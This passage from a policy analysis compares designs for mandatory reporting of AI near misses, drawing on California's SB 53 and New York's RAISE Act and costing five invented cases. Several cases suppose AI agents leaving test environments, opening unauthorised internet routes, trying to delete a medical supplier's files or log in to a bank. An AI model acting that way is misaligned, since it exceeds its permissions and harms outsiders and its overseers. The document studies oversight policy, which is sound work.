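AI reports need tighter security than railway reports, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test may contain working instructions for an attack, while a report that a driver missed a speed limit is no use to a criminal. NASA's public database would therefore be a risky model to copy in full. The recipient could first send the technical details to the companies that can fix the flaw, and publish a general description after the fix. Many near misses don't need this delay. For example, a warning that a test environment was connected to the internet by mistake gives attackers little help, and other developers could check their own settings the same day.

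## Tiered reporting duties compared on five developers

Even a trusted recipient can learn only from the organisations that report to it, and legislators have disagreed about which ones should. California and New York both considered wider duties than the ones they passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final votes, lists late amendments that limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, raised the revenue threshold for counting as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits.

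New York's bill changed in a similar way. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite would require disclosure only after harm occurred. The rewrite also left out a provision on companies that use large models to train smaller ones.

These laws therefore can't show how a duty to report near misses would affect organisations of different sizes. Invented cases can at least show who would have to report and how much work reporting would take.

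### Five near misses

| Organisation | Near miss | What prevented harm |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer with 5,000 staff and $10 billion in revenue | Agents in an internal test open an unauthorised route to the internet | A monitor closes the route before they reach anyone's systems |
| Lab with 40 staff and $20 million in revenue that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | An intruder starts copying the model's weights | An engineer notices the traffic and cuts the connection |
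| Company with 12 staff that modifies an open-weight model, trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, to test clients' security | Its agent follows a link out of a client's network and tries to delete a medical supplier's files | The password it found had expired the day before |
| Evaluator with six staff that tests other companies' strongest models | A model leaves the test environment and tries to log in to a real bank | The bank locks the account |
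| Start-up with five staff and a weak model that drafts customer-service replies | The model promises a $40 refund that a shop doesn't owe | A shop employee deletes the draft |

The start-up's near miss could have cost a shop $40. The other four could have done serious harm.

### Who would have to report

| Basis of the duty | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A regulator that can fine them | First notice in 72 hours, full investigation in 30 days |
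| Computing power | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same regulator | The same |
| Everyone | Any organisation that trains, modifies, tests or runs AI models | The same regulator | The same |
| Danger | Anyone whose agents have dangerous permissions, or who holds the weights of a model above 10²⁶ operations | A body that cannot punish them | First notice in 72 hours, later detail in 30 days, scaled to staff |

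The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- A first notice takes 2 hours and a full investigation takes 80, whoever does the work. Both figures are guesses.
- In the danger-based design, an organisation with 250 or more staff does the whole investigation. One with 25 to 249 does 40 hours of it, and a smaller one does 8 hours, mainly handing over logs and answering questions. The recipient does the rest.
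- Every organisation notices its near miss and obeys the law.
- The hours don't include running monitors, deciding whether an event is reportable or repairing the fault.

| Hours of work | Revenue | Computing power | Everyone | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| 40-person lab | No duty | 82 | 82 | 42 |
| 12-person security company | No duty | No duty | 82 | 10 |
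| Six-person evaluator | No duty | No duty | 82 | 10 |
| Five-person start-up | No duty | No duty | 82 | No duty |
| **Total for the organisations** | 82 | 164 | 410 | 144 |
| **Recipient's share of investigations** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 184 |
| **Serious near misses reported, out of four** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

A duty based on revenue misses three of the four serious events. One based on computing power covers the lab but still leaves out the security company and the evaluator, although their agents were already trying to get into outsiders' systems.

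The model's developer might have to report the evaluator's event instead. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a near-miss duty used the same words, the developer would have to report the event once the evaluator disclosed it. But an evaluator that depends on that developer for work has a reason not to disclose it.

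A duty on everyone brings in all four serious events and the $40 refund. One pointless report does little damage, but the start-up's model might make a similar mistake every week:

52 × 82 = 4,264 hours a year

That is more than two full-time jobs in a company of five.

Under the danger-based design, each reported event still takes 82 hours to investigate, but the recipient does 184 of the 328 hours in total. This matters most to the smallest organisations. For the evaluator, 82 hours is about a third of its staff's weekly working time, and 10 hours is about 4%. For the large developer, 82 hours is 0.04%.

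If a full investigation took 20 hours instead of 80, the evaluator would spend 22 hours per event under a universal duty, and the case for doing the work on its behalf would be much weaker. The number of serious near misses reported would stay the same. The table has one near miss per organisation, but a large developer would probably have many more than a small one.

### How the danger-based design would work

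An organisation would have the duty if its agents could do certain things without a person's approval, such as moving money or running commands on other people's computers. It would report when an agent used, or tried to use, such a permission in a way nobody had authorised. Anyone holding the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would also report attempts to steal them. The start-up would have the duty too if it let its weak model issue refunds on its own, unless the law exempted small payments.

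California and New York both ask developers to explain in their first notice why an incident qualifies, which a founder may be unable to do without a lawyer. A better form would have boxes to tick for the kind of event, and spaces for the date, the model, its permissions, any outside systems involved and whether the danger has stopped.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that "all facts may not be known within 15 days of discovery". The Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause. Both are right, and a 72-hour deadline makes the problem worse, so companies should only have to include what they already know in the first notice. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting of this kind for severe AI incidents.

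Under the EU's code of practice, companies already add detail in stages. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a company updates its first report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. An incident that took 12 weeks to resolve would require four or five documents. A large developer can manage that, but a 12-person company should be allowed to answer the recipient's questions once and hand over its logs instead.

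**Investigation.** The recipient would investigate for small organisations or pay somebody else to do it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents but has no regulatory power, is a useful model. Wei and Heim report that it lets outside parties take part, and that they are more willing to do so because they get information about the accident.

Staff numbers are a poor guide to who should pay for help. In the table, the 40-person lab gets 40 hours of help, although it probably spent tens of millions of dollars or more on training its model. The body that receives the reports could do that work and bill the lab. Large developers could cover the cost for companies that can't pay, since New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its AI office.

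**Limited immunity.** Organisations of every size would get the protection already suggested for small developers. They would not be fined for a fault that they report promptly and fix by an agreed date, and the report would stay out of court. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected reports from legal discovery. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the survey supports keeping reports out of court as well as waiving fines.

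Protection from retaliation should also extend beyond employees. A late amendment to SB 53 removed contractors from its protections, so the law doesn't cover outside red-teamers and auditors. The six-person evaluator does this kind of work.

A regulator, not the recipient of the reports, would punish an organisation for knowingly failing to report, deleting logs or lying to investigators. It would not punish an honest failure to notice a near miss. Small organisations would also face fines, in proportion to their revenue but with a minimum, because a company with no sales would otherwise pay nothing.

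### Whether small firms would hide or leave

The American Innovators Network campaigned against New York's original bill. City & State (2025) describes the network as a coalition of early-stage AI start-ups and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. On its web page *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, the network predicted that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens" and drive businesses out of the state. The AI Alliance, which speaks for open-source developers, warned of "a flight of AI developers" and thought the bill would effectively ban the release of large open-source models in New York.

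Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for AI development, not to "smaller developers that modify existing frontier models". That was a good answer for the original bill, but supporters of a danger-based duty want to include some of those developers, so they have to show that the duty is light. Ten hours for each serious near miss is a much smaller burden than the safety plans and audits that start-ups feared.

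Leaving the state would also achieve little, because the law's text, published by the New York State Senate, covers frontier models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its office. If a near-miss law used the same rule, a company would have to give up its New York customers to avoid it. After Hochul signed the bill, the Network said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that it appreciated the amendments for small companies but still worried about a patchwork of state rules.

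Hiding near misses is a more serious risk, because fines deter little when discovery is unlikely. If the chance of discovery is 2%, being caught would have to cost a company more than $10 million to outweigh a $200,000 loss from disclosure. Safe ways for staff and contractors to report would raise the chance of discovery, and keeping reports confidential would reduce the loss from disclosure.

Companies may also avoid keeping records that could be used against them. Wei and Heim cite research that firms sometimes document less because they fear lawsuits. The law would need to require logs separately, because otherwise a company could avoid penalties for concealment by recording nothing.

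### Whether firms would split up or stay under a line

Companies exploit gaps in reporting laws. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Vague rules also encourage evasion. When American regulators asked for documents about safety defects, some carmakers denied that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same fault.

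Critics in the California debate worried more about dangerous models falling below the threshold than about companies splitting up. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he wrote that its focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". In a letter opposing that bill, CCIA (2024) called its approach "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". The expert group that Newsom then appointed cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general size, because these may miss small developers of risky models and catch large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

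A company would gain little by splitting up under the danger-based design, since its size affects only how much help it gets. A 300-person company that split into 15 companies of 20 would save 72 hours on each near miss, worth $7,200 at $100 an hour. Legal fees could easily exceed that. Counting affiliates together, as the state laws already do for revenue, would remove the saving.

A company could also escape the duty by removing its agents' dangerous permissions, but that would make the agents safer. The worrying loophole is that an employee could approve every request without reading it. An auditor could test for this by inserting ten requests that any attentive person would refuse. If the employee approved nine of them, the law should treat the agent as acting without approval.

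### Whether immunity would shelter the reckless

Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill, told Transformer that the law had to provide "a countervailing force to the extremely strong incentive to take a shortcut". The article, *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, quotes this as a reason for safety rules in general, but it is also a fair objection to immunity. If a company can save money by skipping a safeguard and pays no fine when the agent misbehaves, it has more reason to skip it.

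The proposal closest to immunity in these debates is a "right to cure", a period in which a company can correct a violation without punishment. The business groups asked California for at least 60 days. Bores rejected a similar idea for New York as toothless. A right to cure would help even a company that hid a near miss until a regulator found it, because the company could then file the missing report and avoid punishment. Immunity for prompt reports would protect only companies that came forward before the regulator found out.

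Some reckless companies would still benefit. Suppose the 12-person security company switched off a monitor to save money and promptly reported what its agent did next. The report shouldn't protect the company, but somebody would have to establish why the monitor was off. The recipient could pass clear evidence of recklessness to the regulator, as NASA passes on reports of crimes, but that would deter some honest reporters who were unsure how others would judge their conduct. Narrow exceptions, decided by a panel outside the recipient, seem the best compromise. It is reasonable to accept a few undeserved waivers in order to learn about dangerous faults that would otherwise stay hidden.

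### Whether reports would swamp the recipient

The Frontier Model Forum objects to the volume of reports and also warns that being able to receive reports doesn't mean being able to act on them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that New York's original bill would lead to unnecessary reports because it defined incidents broadly and set a 72-hour deadline. Bores replied that the deadline applied only to a short initial report.

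New York's AI office has a capacity problem. Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that the office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect.

Suppose 1,000 small organisations fall under the danger-based duty, each has two reportable near misses a year, and they report 20% of them:

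1,000 × 2 × 0.20 = 400 reports a year

Suppose also that sorting a report takes an hour, that the recipient spends 72 hours on each investigation, and that an investigator works 1,800 hours a year. Investigating every report would require:

(400 + 400 × 72) ÷ 1,800 = 16 investigators

Investigating one in ten would require:

(400 + 40 × 72) ÷ 1,800 = 1.8 investigators

The second figure is affordable, but a successful scheme would receive more reports. If the organisations reported 80% of their near misses, the recipient would need about seven investigators to keep investigating one report in ten. The law should therefore promise small organisations a reply to every report, but an investigation of only the most useful ones. It should also let the budget grow with the number of reports.

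Duplicate reports would waste developers' and agencies' time. Wei and Heim note that 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, and that some of these requirements overlap. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of chemical spills, railway accidents and other emergencies in one place, and forwards each to the right agency. AI developers need something similar, especially if more states pass their own laws.

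### Whether anyone can measure danger before an event

In a letter opposing SB 53, business groups wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can build risky models and gave DeepSeek as an example. They also criticised the bill's whistleblower rules for using "inherently subjective" terms such as a "specific and substantial danger". Both points are reasonable, but a law based on risk will reach the right companies only if people can agree on what is risky.

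The danger-based design requires few predictions and no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, because an inspector can check an agent's permissions beforehand and its logs afterwards.

But permissions don't capture every danger. A chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon may have no permissions, and the person who asked may be the only one who knows what it answered. The computing threshold would cover only some developers of such models. So the objection is right about misuse through conversation, but much weaker for agents.

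### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

The American Innovators Network argued that New York's original bill "shifts the playing field in favor of large incumbents" because small companies are least able to handle the paperwork. In California, Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". The trade groups, which represent many of the largest technology companies, objected to the focus on large developers. Each position has a reasonable argument behind it, but the start-up lobby and the trade groups both favoured rules that would burden their own members less.

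Scaling the paperwork to company size reduces small developers' disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Ten hours is 4% of the evaluator's weekly staff time, about 100 times the share that 82 hours represents for the large developer. Monitoring also has costs that don't shrink with company size. In return, small companies would get expert investigations and warnings based on other companies' near misses, which large developers can more easily provide for themselves.

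The people who write the list of dangerous permissions could favour incumbents more than the reporting hours do. If large developers draft it, they might exempt their own internal tests but include every small company whose agents can send an email. Charging large developers for the recipient's work creates a similar risk, since they might expect influence in return. A compulsory levy would give them less leverage than voluntary contributions.

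Start-ups and investors are not all on one side either. Transformer lists both among the supporters of New York's bill.

### How to tell whether a scheme works

Under the reporting equation, the number of reports can't show whether any of these designs works. The recipient needs an independent check, like the one federal inspectors made of hospitals.

Auditors could choose 40 of the 1,000 small organisations at random each year. Serious events are too rare to find by reading logs at random, so auditors would search the logs for actions on the law's list, such as logins to outside systems, and examine those by hand. At 40 hours per organisation, this would take 1,600 hours a year, slightly less than one full-time job.

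Suppose the auditors find 50 reportable near misses and the recipient had heard of 10 of them. The estimated reporting rate is 20%, with a margin of error from about 9% to 31%. A rise to 40% the next year, or 20 out of 50, would probably be real, but a rise to 25% could easily be chance. The true margins would be somewhat wider, because near misses at the same company tend to resemble one another.

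These audits would measure reporting better than they would deter concealment, because an organisation would have only a 4% chance of being selected each year. Auditors should pass evidence of deliberate concealment to the regulator but use honest omissions only for the estimate, or companies will treat every audit as a prosecution. Auditors should also record how often logs are missing, since a company with no logs would otherwise appear to have had no near misses.

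California has no such audits. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that after SB 53 lost its audit requirement, catching a company that broke its safety promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

**Comparison with outsiders' findings.** Victims, researchers and journalists find some events on their own. If they find 25 in a year and the recipient already had reports of 10, the estimated reporting rate is 40%. With 400 reports in total, the estimated number of events is:

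400 × 25 ÷ 10 = 1,000

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two catches. It assumes that being in one catch doesn't affect an animal's chance of being in the other, which is unlikely to hold for AI near misses. A company has more reason to report an event that a bank or a journalist may have seen, so the method will probably overstate the reporting rate. In this example, the log audits found a rate of 20%, which implies 2,000 events rather than 1,000. The recipient should also count only reports that arrived before the outsider's discovery became known.

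Comparing sources has worked in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten systems besides the main one contribute reports. Comparing sources may be harder for AI near misses, which may leave only a line in a log, without physical evidence like the damaged aircraft or dead bird that a bird strike often leaves.

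The recipient also has to look for outsiders' findings instead of waiting for them. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider and 26% told the manufacturer, but only 10% told a government agency. So most complaints about an AI agent will probably go to the company that sold it. The EU's code already requires its signatories to give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and to check the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents. A near-miss scheme could have companies keep the complaints they receive for the auditors.

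A legislature could introduce free investigations in stages to test whether they increase reporting. In the first year, half of the small organisations, chosen at random, would get free investigations as well as the reporting duty and the immunity, while the other half would get only the duty and the immunity. Auditors would then compare the share of near misses that each half had reported. If free investigations made no difference, the recipient of the reports could spend that money on more audits or faster warnings.
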